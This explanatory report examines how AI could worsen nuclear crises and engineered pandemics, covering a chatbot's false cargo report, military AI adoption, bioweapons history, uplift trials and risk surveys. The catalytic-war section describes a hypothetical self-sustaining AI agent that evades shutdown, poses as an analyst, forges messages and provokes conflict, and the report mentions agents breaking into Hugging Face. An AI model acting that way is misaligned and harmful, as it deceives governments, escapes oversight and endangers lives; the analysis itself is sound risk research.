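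The reaction in Chinese state media was fairly restrained. Feng (2026), in *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation*, quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University as saying that AI's advantages become risks when speed takes precedence over verification.

No published account suggests that the Chinese side used AI, so the episode is not a case of AI systems provoking each other. It also fails Hammond and colleagues' test, because one chatbot was enough to cause it. It is still relevant to an earlier step in the argument, whether armed forces would act on an AI system's mistake, because here they came close to doing so.

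People have made the same kind of mistake without AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none, and the dispute ended without violence. A boarding in 2026 might have ended the same way, but it would have been more dangerous, because it would have been an armed raid during a war rather than an inspection both sides had agreed to.

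### What AI could change in a crisis

The ship and the two Soviet systems suggest several ways AI could make a crisis more dangerous, though the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Leaders and officers might have less time to decide. In 1995, Russian nuclear forces went on high alert for about eight minutes after scientists in Norway launched a rocket to study the northern lights. People under this kind of pressure make mistakes even with good equipment. In December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down a friendly fighter jet over the Red Sea. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), which draws on the Navy's investigation, reports that the crew mistook friendly aircraft for anti-ship missiles, and that the mistake became clear when someone radioed them to stop shooting. Houthi forces had fired dozens of real anti-ship missiles in the preceding months.

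The *Gettysburg* case is evidence that haste causes errors, but it does not show that AI causes haste. AI gives a state's leaders more time to think if it speeds up their own analysts, and less if it speeds up the enemy's forces. In RAND's wargame, the speed of autonomous systems on both sides led to unintended escalation. Armies may also use any time they save to act sooner. Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*.

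People may also defer too readily to machines. The operators of the missile defence system that shot down a British plane in 2003 could have overridden it and didn't. Several of CNN's sources said that younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This testimony doesn't show how often anyone gets it wrong. One source said that similar AI errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence agencies, but nobody has published a count or compared it with the errors analysts make without AI.

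The second use of AI in the ship episode may have mattered as much as the first. An officer who reads a chatbot's answer on a screen knows to be careful with it, but has much less reason to doubt the same answer in the format of an ordinary intelligence report. The officer may assume that an experienced analyst has weighed the evidence, and so defer to a machine without knowing that one was involved.

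The officials who stopped the operation did not defer, and they had time to look again. A ship takes days to cross a sea, but a missile crosses an ocean in about half an hour, so the same check would be much harder during a suspected nuclear attack.

Institutions that seem independent could also share errors. Suppose three agencies each have a one in ten chance of misreading a document. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong only one time in a thousand, so a president can reasonably trust their agreement. If all three consult the same model and any mistake it makes is repeated in all three readings, they will all be wrong one time in ten, and their agreement is little better evidence than one agency's reading.

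There is some reason to think that one model could mislead several agencies at once. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools were mostly copies of commercial ones. HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* summarises an opinion piece arguing that the CIA, the State Department and the armed services will probably rely on the same few models. Its author recalls the meeting in May 2011 at which President Obama's advisers gave him different estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was in a compound in Pakistan. If an AI system had merged their estimates into a single figure of 63.7%, the result would have sounded more precise but hidden the disagreement. An error shared across agencies is plausible, but so far it is only a prediction. The ship episode involved one analyst.

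An enemy or a third party could feed false data to an AI system. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reports that an American special operations leader has this concern, and that officials expect AI to make information that is already unclear even worse. Governments are interested in producing such material as well as detecting it. Biddle (2025), in *Pentagon Document*, describes American interest in using AI to generate propaganda abroad. The chatbot in the ship episode drew on public information as well as secret intelligence. Anyone can add to public information, so an enemy might be able to mislead a similar system just by publishing some convincing shipping records. But there seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state misleading a rival's military AI in this way during a crisis.

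Finally, a government might not know whether a rival's forces acted on a person's orders. This problem is older than AI. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without authorisation from Moscow. Some of President Kennedy's advisers thought the Kremlin had escalated deliberately and favoured an attack on the missile site, but Kennedy held back. AI agents could make such doubts more common, since OpenAI needed a week to find out that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. The doubt could also help to keep the peace by giving both governments an excuse not to retaliate, but only if the victim believes that the attack may have been unauthorised.

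### Language models in military work in 2026

How much these dangers matter depends on how widely armed forces use language models, and for what. The best evidence comes from the United States. In January 2026 its defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a memo calling for "an 'AI-first' warfighting force" and a strategy for adopting AI faster. According to Hindustan Times, the strategy would give the defence department's three million military and civilian personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels".

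GenAI.mil, a platform for military users, helps with research, formatting documents and analysing images and video. The Pentagon has said that more than 1.3 million people had used it within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. That is fewer than 80 prompts each on average, so most of this use was probably light, and much of it was probably routine office work.

Several companies supply the models. Google won a $200 million contract in July 2025, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* also reports an agreement over SpaceXAI's Grok in February 2026 and a partnership with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon in May. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models to develop autonomous weapons, and the government briefly banned the company. So a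 supplier can refuse some uses, but the military can turn to a competitor.

Accounts of the war with Iran are less specific. Hegseth said that American forces were using "every tool of AI". In March, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the industry, warned in PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026) that the tools were not safe or reliable enough to help select and attack targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the military missed a note identifying one target as a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said there was no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a profession over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. If so, the military is adopting AI for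 targeting when it has few experts left to check the results.

"AI" in these accounts can mean either a language model or software that recognises objects in images, so the accounts don't show how much of the targeting depended on language models. Errors in war are also easy to blame on AI before anyone knows the cause. When friendly fire brought down American aircraft in Kuwait, many observers suspected a Patriot, the type of missile system involved in the 2003 accident. But New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI* notes that anonymous sources blamed a Kuwaiti fighter jet, and that neither government had explained what happened.

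The best systematic evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress. On 14 October 2026 it published a survey of officials responsible for ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, including tools that identify targets and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) summarises the answers.

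- Six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in using the system in an operational environment.
- Four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, which date from 2021.
- Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after its deployment.

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, some were at an early stage, and most teams had taken at least the first steps to follow the principles. Finding risks may also mean that a team is doing its job. The staffing shortfall is harder to excuse, as the office that helps teach these principles throughout the Pentagon had filled only three of its ten approved posts by February.

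Under new purchasing rules from October, language models should prioritise factual accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*, a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written complaint about a model's output. Complaints may improve the next version of a model, but the process is too slow to have helped the officers who were about to board the ship.

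Much less is public about other countries. China's 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and Russia has argued at UN talks on autonomous weapons that people should keep control of them but that each state should decide how. These statements describe ambitions and legal positions, with almost no detail about daily use. The ship episode became public because American officials talked to journalists, and the survey exists because Congress has its own investigators. The lack of similar stories from Beijing or Moscow is therefore not a sign that their armed forces are more careful. It also means there is no public evidence that two hostile armies' language models have influenced each other's decisions in a crisis.

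### War provoked by a third party

Ankit Panda, a specialist in nuclear policy, argues in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War* (2026) that an AI agent belonging to nobody could be the third party in a catalytic war. A *catalytic war* is a war between two nuclear powers that a third party deliberately provokes, or makes worse, because it has something to gain. Strategists have usually imagined the third party as an ally, a smaller nuclear state or a terrorist group.

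Panda describes a *self-sovereign* AI, one that can earn enough money to pay for its own computing and so keep running without human help. It would be hard to shut down because it would not depend on a single company's machines. Panda gives several examples of how it could cause a nuclear war without having access to nuclear weapons or wanting a war.

- It pays criminals or a militia to attack people on a disputed border between two nuclear powers.
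- It poses for years as an independent analyst of one state's missiles and is always right. In a crisis it publishes false evidence that this state has moved warheads to a forward base, and the other state's intelligence service believes it.
- It breaks into a poorly protected network and sends one government false messages in the other's name.
- It depends on computing that two rival powers are about to regulate, so it creates a crisis to distract them.

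In his last example, one state discovers the agent during a crisis but wrongly concludes that the rival controls it.

Panda presents this as a possibility that deserves study and doesn't estimate how likely it is. For it to happen, an agent would have to support itself and avoid being shut down, and Panda says only that such a system is probably getting closer. The agent would also need a goal that a crisis would serve, and it would have to deceive at least one intelligence service. Leaders on both sides would then have to choose to fight.

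The motive is probably the weakest part of the argument. An agent that wants more computing power has good reason to avoid a nuclear war, which would destroy data centres and the power stations that supply them. It might want a limited crisis and lose control of it, as human governments have. Or it might provoke a border clash as a side effect of some other plan, without considering war at all. Both are possible, but they require the agent to be clever enough to manipulate states and still careless about its own survival.

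The last two steps have better historical support. In December 2001 gunmen attacked India's parliament. India held Pakistan responsible for supporting them, and the two nuclear powers massed hundreds of thousands of troops on their border for months. After militant attacks in Kashmir in 2019 and 2025, India struck targets inside Pakistan and Pakistan retaliated. A small group can therefore start a crisis between nuclear powers, and even limited fighting, especially if one side thinks the other is behind the group. Panda's agent would pose the same attribution problem. But neither country used nuclear weapons in any of these crises, and the governments ended each one within days or months.

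A terrorist group, or a state that wanted two rivals to weaken each other, could use most of the same methods, including the false analyst and the forged messages, with ordinary AI agents. Panda notes that earlier research had already considered AI in the hands of such groups. This scenario requires fewer assumptions than one with a self-sufficient AI, so it seems the more likely danger in the next few years. It is also closer to conflict between AI systems controlled by different people, because the forgeries would be most effective if each government relied on AI to analyse them.

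### Could AI make false alarms rarer?

AI could also prevent these kinds of error. In 1983, a system that compared satellite images with radar and weather data within seconds might have recognised that sunlight had caused the alarm, and Petrov would not have had to wait. A second system could have checked the claim about the ship's cargo before the report went out.

There is some evidence that AI improves intelligence work. Fortune's *US intelligence agencies using generative AI* (2024) describes a company that used AI to search unclassified data for signs of Chinese fentanyl trafficking, with results that far exceeded those of human analysts alone. But there were many real traffickers to find, and investigators had time to rule out innocent suspects, so a longer list was useful. Nuclear attack warnings are different because nearly all of them are false and there is little time to check.

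Even if AI made false alarms much rarer, they could still outnumber real attacks. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a real surprise attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. There would then be about 100 false alarms for every real attack. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, there would be one about every 270 years, but still about ten for every real attack.

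The danger of a mistaken launch depends on how often false alarms happen and how likely people are to act on one. Suppose a new warning system produces a tenth as many false alarms as the old one, and leaders would have acted on one in 100 of the old system's false alarms. If they would act on the same share of the new system's, the danger falls to a tenth of what it was. But if they trust the new system so much that they would act on one in five, the danger doubles.

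Better AI makes a mistaken launch less likely only if people's trust in the system grows more slowly than its accuracy. Officers who see a false alarm every few years learn to doubt the system, but they may not if they have never seen it fail. Armed forces could test this by inserting realistic false alarms into exercises without warning staff, then comparing how often staff identify the false alarms with and without AI.

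## Engineered pandemics: how rivalry between controllers could produce them

Conflict over biological weapons moves more slowly than a nuclear crisis, because a government can be wrong about a rival's laboratory for decades, while a false missile alarm ends within the hour when no missiles arrive. This conflict has left a long record of suspicion, secrecy and accidents. Most of that record doesn't involve AI, but it shows how several parties could together cause a pandemic that none of them would have caused alone.

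### A ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme. Britain, which had also given up its programme, proposed a treaty to ban these weapons everywhere. According to CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, the British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site checks. The United States and the Soviet Union deleted both provisions when they negotiated the final text.

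The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons but permits work for protective purposes. No independent body exists to inspect the 189 countries that have joined (Prior, 2026, *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban*).

Inspectors would also have a harder job than in nuclear arms control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors could tell the missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no such measurement separates a vaccine laboratory from a weapons laboratory. Both may grow dangerous organisms with much the same equipment, and they may differ mainly in what their staff intend to do with the results.

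Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are trying to strengthen it before a review conference in 2027. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that after their August session they had only five days left to negotiate their recommendations, which are to cover verification and six other subjects. The clearest progress was on a system for tracking new science.

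### How suspicion helped a secret programme grow

The Soviet Union signed the convention while starting a massive expansion of its own biological weapons programme, according to FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The programme became by far the largest of its kind. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to expand between 1969 and 1971, when the United States was giving up its own biological weapons.

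Soviet officials don't seem to have believed that the United States had stopped developing biological weapons. Foreign journalists watched the Americans destroy their stocks, but when the Soviet health minister toured a former weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. Scientists from the Soviet programme later said that the KGB had made them all attend briefings claiming that the United States was still developing these weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. According to the official account, the United States had just moved the work to universities and private companies.

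Soviet officers may also have misread what Americans published. In 1970 an American army journal printed a speculative article about a new kind of biological weapon. In the Soviet Union, such an article would almost always have signalled official approval, and Zilinskas thinks the Soviet military probably assumed the same of the American one.

American intelligence then made the suspicion worse. A Soviet general secretly working for the Americans told Moscow falsely that the United States still had a hidden biological weapons programme. Garthoff (2000), in *Polyakov's Run*, asks whether the deception backfired. Soviet leaders intensified their own biological weapons work at about the time the false information arrived, in January 1973. The timing doesn't prove that the deception was responsible, and the deception can't explain the original Soviet decision, which came earlier.

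The programme also had domestic causes. Yuri Ovchinnikov, the biochemist who did most to promote it, wanted money for modern biology, in which the Soviet Union had fallen far behind the West. He supposedly said that nobody in the Communist Party's leadership would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but former weapons scientists agreed that Ovchinnikov was influential. Some thought he had no personal interest in weapons. For people like him, the American threat was a useful argument whether or not it was real.

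It is uncertain how much each motive mattered, because the Soviet documents are still secret and most of what outsiders know comes from civilian scientists who weren't cleared to know why leaders made their decisions. But Zilinskas thinks the heads of the Soviet intelligence services had access to information showing that the Americans had stopped. Soviet military intelligence routinely exaggerated American strength, which helped win funding for new weapons.

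An AI adviser with access to the raw intelligence might have corrected this mistake, but the intelligence services would have chosen what it could read. If it had received only their exaggerated reports, or had received the American deception and had no way to check it, it would have recommended a Soviet programme in good faith.

### When defence looks like attack

Vaccine and weapons laboratories look so alike that even a genuinely defensive programme can seem like preparation for a biological attack, which makes the security dilemma especially severe.

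During the Cold War, the US Defense Intelligence Agency inferred Soviet intentions from the size and scope of the country's biological research, which the agency considered far greater than protection could justify. The inference was correct, but this method depends on weapons programmes being large. If AI lets a small team do the work of a big institute, a weapons programme could look no larger than an ordinary research group, and governments would have less reason to be reassured by a rival's programme that looked small.

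*Russian disinformation related to biological weapons, 1998-2021* (2021) documents more than twenty years of accusations in the other direction. Russia falsely claimed that laboratories in neighbouring countries, especially Georgia, belonged to an American weapons programme and were attacking Russia with many pathogens. The claims show how easily a government can present a foreign laboratory as a weapons site, and why denials persuade few people who already distrust the accused. They aren't evidence that Russian leaders misread defensive work, because they were deliberate disinformation.

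Intent can be hard to recognise even with unusually good information. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had blocked scientists whose use of its Claude models could have supported biological weapons. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reports that the company found about 35 potentially worrying research efforts in 30 days of activity but couldn't be sure whether any of the people meant harm. They were working scientists, and some had disguised the purpose of their research. One scientist sought help with a grant application for work that could have made a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic became more concerned when it found signs that a military research body was involved.

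Anthropic could read what these scientists had asked its models. A foreign intelligence service would usually have to infer intent from purchases, satellite images and gaps in the published literature, which are much weaker evidence. Anthropic blocked the research without waiting to be certain. That is a sensible policy for a company, because a mistake only delays a legitimate project. A government that acts before it is certain about a rival's laboratory may resort to sabotage or start a weapons programme of its own.

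### Accidents in secret and hurried work

Biological weapons programmes can release a pathogen by accident, even if nobody intends to use the weapons. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) lists 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 infected people in the community and 29 killed someone. The list covers both civilian and military laboratories. The true number of leaks is probably higher, because secret programmes have a reason not to report theirs.

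The best-known military leak happened in April 1979 in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Someone at a military anthrax plant removed a clogged filter, and nobody replaced it. The machines ran without it for several hours, and anthrax spores drifted over the neighbourhood. Soviet reports gave 96 cases and 66 deaths, while witnesses estimated about 105 deaths. The true figure is unknown, partly because the KGB destroyed most of the hospital records.

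Workers had complained earlier about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Senior officers at the plant knew about the leak, but according to Dhawan and colleagues nobody told the city's officials or the defence ministry in Moscow. The authorities then blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate. President Yeltsin admitted what had happened thirteen years after the leak. Until then, a foreign government could not have trusted Moscow's explanation. In 1990, when the United States and Britain protested about the weapons programme, a scientist brought the official reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister. CISSM (2019) quotes Karpov as telling him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

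Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, so the Sverdlovsk outbreak stayed local. Other Soviet accidents involved contagious diseases. In 1937 a scientist testing a plague vaccine unknowingly infected himself, travelled to Moscow and infected two other people. All three died, and Zilinskas credits the health authorities' fast work with preventing a larger outbreak. In the early 1970s, smallpox from an open-air weapons test infected a scientist on a research ship. She carried it to her home port, where several people died.

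The accident that most resembles an outcome of rivalry is the influenza pandemic of 1977, which involved no weapon. A strain that had been extinct for about twenty years reappeared in China and the Soviet Union and then spread around the world. Its genes closely matched those of strains from around 1950, which suggests that someone had kept it in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues consider it plausible that a Chinese or Soviet vaccine laboratory had revived the strain in response to an American vaccination programme. The United States had started that programme because it feared a pandemic after a 1976 outbreak at an army base. If this explanation is right, one country's precaution prompted another country's precaution, which caused the kind of pandemic both feared. The disease was mild in most young people, but estimates of the death toll vary widely.

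This is only a partial precedent for the story of the two biodefence programmes in the first section, because the two countries were probably responding to the same natural disease rather than to each other's weapons. But it required no malice, and it shows that defensive work in one country can cause a release in another.

Haste makes such accidents more likely. In 1955 American officials, under political pressure, licensed the first polio vaccine within a day, despite warnings from scientists that the method of inactivating the virus was unreliable. Some batches from Cutter Laboratories contained live virus, which left 164 people severely paralysed and killed 10. A government that thought a rival was about to release a pathogen would be under far more pressure to skip tests. AI could prevent some errors by checking procedures and equipment, but if it lets each laboratory run more experiments,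 it also creates more opportunities for accidents.

### A deterrent that nobody knows about

A state may also keep pathogens to discourage others from using theirs. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. NTI's *Russia Biological Overview* explains that the Soviet Union treated the protocol as a promise not to use such weapons first, and pursued an offensive programme while bound by it. In 1938 the Soviet defence chief Kliment Voroshilov announced that his country was fully prepared to use biological weapons against an aggressor that had used them. This appalled his colleagues, who wanted the world to believe that only capitalist states had such weapons.

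Possessing biological weapons was illegal after 1972, so the Soviet Union had to hide its arsenal. Zilinskas notes that secrecy preserved the chance of surprising an enemy but meant the weapons couldn't deter anyone. The Soviet Union therefore ran all the risks of a biological arsenal, including accidents, without deterrence, the main benefit a defensive-minded government might have wanted.

A partly hidden deterrent may be worse than an open or a well-hidden one, because a rival that suspects the arsenal but can't measure it may overestimate it and build its own. This is the problem of private information from the theory of war. Disclosure is harder here than usual, because a state that proves it has the weapons also proves it has broken the treaty banning them. For the same reason, two states that both wanted to disarm would struggle to admit which weapons they had.

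### Blaming the wrong party

Retaliation is the most dangerous route to a series of releases. Suppose a disease breaks out in North a month after a border clash. North's AI adviser compares the pathogen's genes with intelligence about South's laboratories and finds a resemblance. South denies responsibility, as it would whether or not it was guilty. The disease actually came from an animal, or from an accident in a third country, but North strikes back.

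Each part of this story except the last has some historical support. As with missile warnings, most alarms would be false, because natural outbreaks are much more common than attacks. Establishing where an outbreak came from can take decades. Chinese and Soviet virologists rejected the idea that the 1977 influenza had come from a laboratory, some Western scientists avoided the subject to protect cooperation during the Cold War, and the idea became widely accepted only in 2009 and 2010. The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute. Even for Sverdlovsk, scientists were still adding genetic evidence 37 years later, when *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) reported anthrax DNA sequenced from victims' tissue.

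But no state is known to have answered a natural or accidental outbreak with a biological attack. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, warn that evidence for one step in a chain of this kind doesn't support the whole chain, and retaliation is the step with the least evidence. Leaders would also have more time than after a missile warning, because an outbreak develops over days and weeks. A state loses little by waiting for better evidence before it retaliates, but waiting would help only if that evidence arrived before public anger or a wider war forced a decision.

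An outbreak mistaken for an attack could start a war, because a nuclear-armed state without biological weapons could retaliate with bombs or missiles. A state with its own pathogens might release whatever it had before the disease disabled its laboratories.

### How small risks add up

The chance of a pandemic rises with the number of parties that hold dangerous pathogens. Suppose 20 states or groups hold them, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of a release that starts a pandemic, by accident or on purpose. Over 30 years, that makes 600 party-years, each with a 99.9% chance of passing without such a release. If the risks are independent, the chance of no release in that time is 0.999^600, or about 55%, so the chance of at least one is about 45%.

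| Parties | Yearly chance for each | Chance of at least one release in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.01% | 6% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 20 | 1% | 99.8% |

These inputs are illustrative. Nobody knows how many secret programmes there are or will be, and the list of past leaks can't give the yearly chance, because most leaks caused small outbreaks and many came from ordinary laboratories. The table shows that changing the yearly chance by a factor of ten in either direction turns even odds into a remote possibility or a near certainty.

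The assumption of independence is also wrong, for two reasons that affect the risk in different directions. The first is that one release can provoke another in retaliation. With independent risks, the chance of two or more releases in 30 years is about 12%. If the first release has a 50% chance of provoking another, that figure rises to about 29%. The chance of at least one release doesn't change, because nobody can retaliate before the first.

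The second reason is that all parties may become more dangerous at the same time. Suppose there is no risk of a release in ordinary years, but each year there is a 1% chance of a crisis in which each party has a 10% chance of a release. Each party's average risk is still 0.1% a year. The chance of at least one release in 30 years falls to about 23%, because the risk is concentrated in a few bad years. But a crisis that causes any release causes 2.3 on average. Rivalry can therefore make pandemics rarer than the simple calculation suggests, while making several at once much more likely.

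### What is known about AI's contribution

Most research on AI and biological weapons measures *uplift*, which is how much more a person achieves with AI help than with ordinary sources. The best experiment so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants worked alone, with goals but no instructions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that doesn't cause disease.

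Seventy-seven randomly chosen participants had access to leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet. The models' special filters against dangerous biology questions were turned off.

In the group with AI, 4 people (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without, so AI gave no measurable advantage on the main test. The group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The group with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues later combined all the tasks and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely on a typical task, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

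Only nine people completed the core tasks, so the trial could have missed a large effect. Participants found the models less useful than they had expected. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, and the models often gave wrong answers on a task that required choosing specific materials. These were weaknesses of mid-2025 models. The result is reassuring about what beginners could do with those models, but it is weak evidence of what they could do with the far more capable models of late 2026.

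Developers have become more worried in their own assessments. Anthropic says that older models such as Claude Opus 4 couldn't give a skilled user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, but that this is no longer true of its newer ones. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June 2026, the company judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, updates that threshold. A company can have good reasons to revise a threshold it sets itself, but revisions make it harder for outsiders to compare its findings from year to year.

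The tests have moved from questions about biology to research tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one test in which OpenAI's model had to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments by seven academics, and another in which it had to carry out simulated laboratory work on harmless organisms. A simulation can't reproduce the practical difficulties that caused most of the people in the trial to fail.

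AI can also design simple genomes. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI helped write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people and are much simpler than most human pathogens, so the result shows that this kind of design is possible in principle, but not that anyone could design a pandemic pathogen.

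None of this evidence measures how much AI would help a state, which matters most for rivalry. The trial tested individuals starting from nothing, whereas a state already has trained biologists, equipment and money. A state may gain less than a novice from basic instruction and more from help with difficult research. It would also use AI for purposes that no uplift trial covers, such as interpreting a rival's purchases or tracing an outbreak. Researchers could test some of this safely by giving AI analysts the records of real vaccine institutes and past weapons programmes, with anything dangerous removed, and measuring how often the analysts confuse the two. They could then let one team's AI respond to another's reports and see whether suspicion grows.

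### Why states might hold back

The most common objection is that a contagious pathogen would spread back to its maker. Soviet planners took this risk seriously, and it affected which weapons they would have chosen, but they still built an arsenal. Many of the scientists whom Zilinskas and his co-author interviewed thought China was a target, and Zilinskas reasons that a contagious disease would have made little sense there because it could have spread to neighbouring countries. The planners may have been willing to use one against the United States, which was an ocean away.

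A government that released a pandemic pathogen would risk infecting its own people. Oceans offer little protection now, and the influenza of 1977 crossed all of them. This risk discourages an attack, but a government might think it could protect its people with a secret vaccine. If AI made vaccines much faster to develop, it could weaken this restraint, because leaders who trusted their vaccine would fear the disease less. They might be wrong to trust it, since a pathogen can change as it spreads, but their decision to attack would depend on what they believed. Fear of infecting their own people also discourages only deliberate release, and a pandemic could start with a laboratory accident.

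States have also mostly held back, though their restraint didn't prevent pathogens from leaking. The United States and Britain gave up their biological weapons without a rival doing the same. The Soviet Union never used its arsenal during the Cold War, and in the late 1960s its military command considered closing the programme, partly because nuclear weapons seemed to make it unnecessary. This is good evidence that states with nuclear weapons see little use for a plague, but weaker evidence about states or groups without them, for which a pathogen might be the only available threat on that scale.

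The last objection is that AI also strengthens defences. It can help detect outbreaks earlier, design vaccines, and screen orders for genetic material so that suppliers can refuse dangerous ones. In late 2026 Britain set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. But The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind as saying that the same information goes into a weapon and a vaccine, so defence and attack may improve together. It is unknown whether AI helps defence or attack more.

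Defences work best against a careless or poorly equipped attacker. Screening orders would stop a beginner who tried to buy dangerous material from a company, but a government can make its own. Early detection helps no matter who caused the outbreak, and it is the only defence that makes every party safer without making any rival look more threatening.

### Why several pathogens are worse than one

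The Soviet plan for all-out war called for waves of plagues to follow the nuclear bombs and kill the survivors, according to Bangor Daily News' *book details soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012). Rivals that each released their pathogens in revenge or panic could produce a similar series without anyone planning it.

Each additional pathogen is another chance for defences to fail. If a country has a 90% chance of containing any one outbreak, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of containing five is about 59%, and its chance of containing ten is about 35%. The outcomes would not be independent, because the outbreaks would compete for the same hospital beds, laboratories, vaccine factories and staff, and nurses ill with one disease couldn't treat patients with another.

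Much of the work would also have to start again for each disease. A test or vaccine for one disease is usually useless against an unrelated one, as is immunity from a past infection. If several diseases with similar early symptoms spread at once, doctors would take longer to realise there was more than one. Investigators would have more sources to trace while governments demanded to know whom to blame.

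Cleaner indoor air, good masks and staying at home can slow almost any pathogen that spreads through the air, even one that nobody has identified. These measures become more valuable as the number of pathogens grows. But people tire of restrictions, and a country can't close its power stations and food suppliers for years.

International help would be least reliable when countries needed it most. Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that even in peacetime, in July 2026, governments still couldn't agree on how to share samples of dangerous pathogens and the vaccines developed from them. Countries that suspected one another of starting the outbreaks would have more reasons to refuse, because a sample could reveal where a pathogen came from, and sending a rival a vaccine would remove one of the rival's reasons not to attack.

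## Surveys, forecasts and scenario studies

There are no past cases to count, so researchers have asked specialists for their judgement, made their own estimates, and written scenarios of how a catastrophe might unfold. Many of these judgements draw on the theories and incidents covered in earlier sections, so they aren't independent evidence.

### What AI risk researchers thought in 2020

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers at organisations that work on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. The results appeared the next year in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Respondents had to suppose that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, and say how likely each of these explanations was:

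- One hostile AI system took over the world.
- Several AI systems learned to seek influence, and people lost control of them.
- AI systems pursued goals that were easy to measure instead of what people wanted.
- AI made a war between humans worse.
- Someone deliberately misused AI outside such a war.
- Something else happened.

The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the first five and 20% for "something else". War therefore ranked about the same as takeover by a single hostile system, which had received far more attention.

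The medians were similar, but respondents disagreed a lot. For every explanation, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant choosing at random.

These figures are shares of the total risk of an existential catastrophe from AI, and the question doesn't specify how large that risk is. A respondent who put the total risk at 10% and attributed 12% of it to war would estimate a 1.2% chance of an existential catastrophe from such a war. The figures exclude wars from which humanity could recover, even one that killed a billion people.

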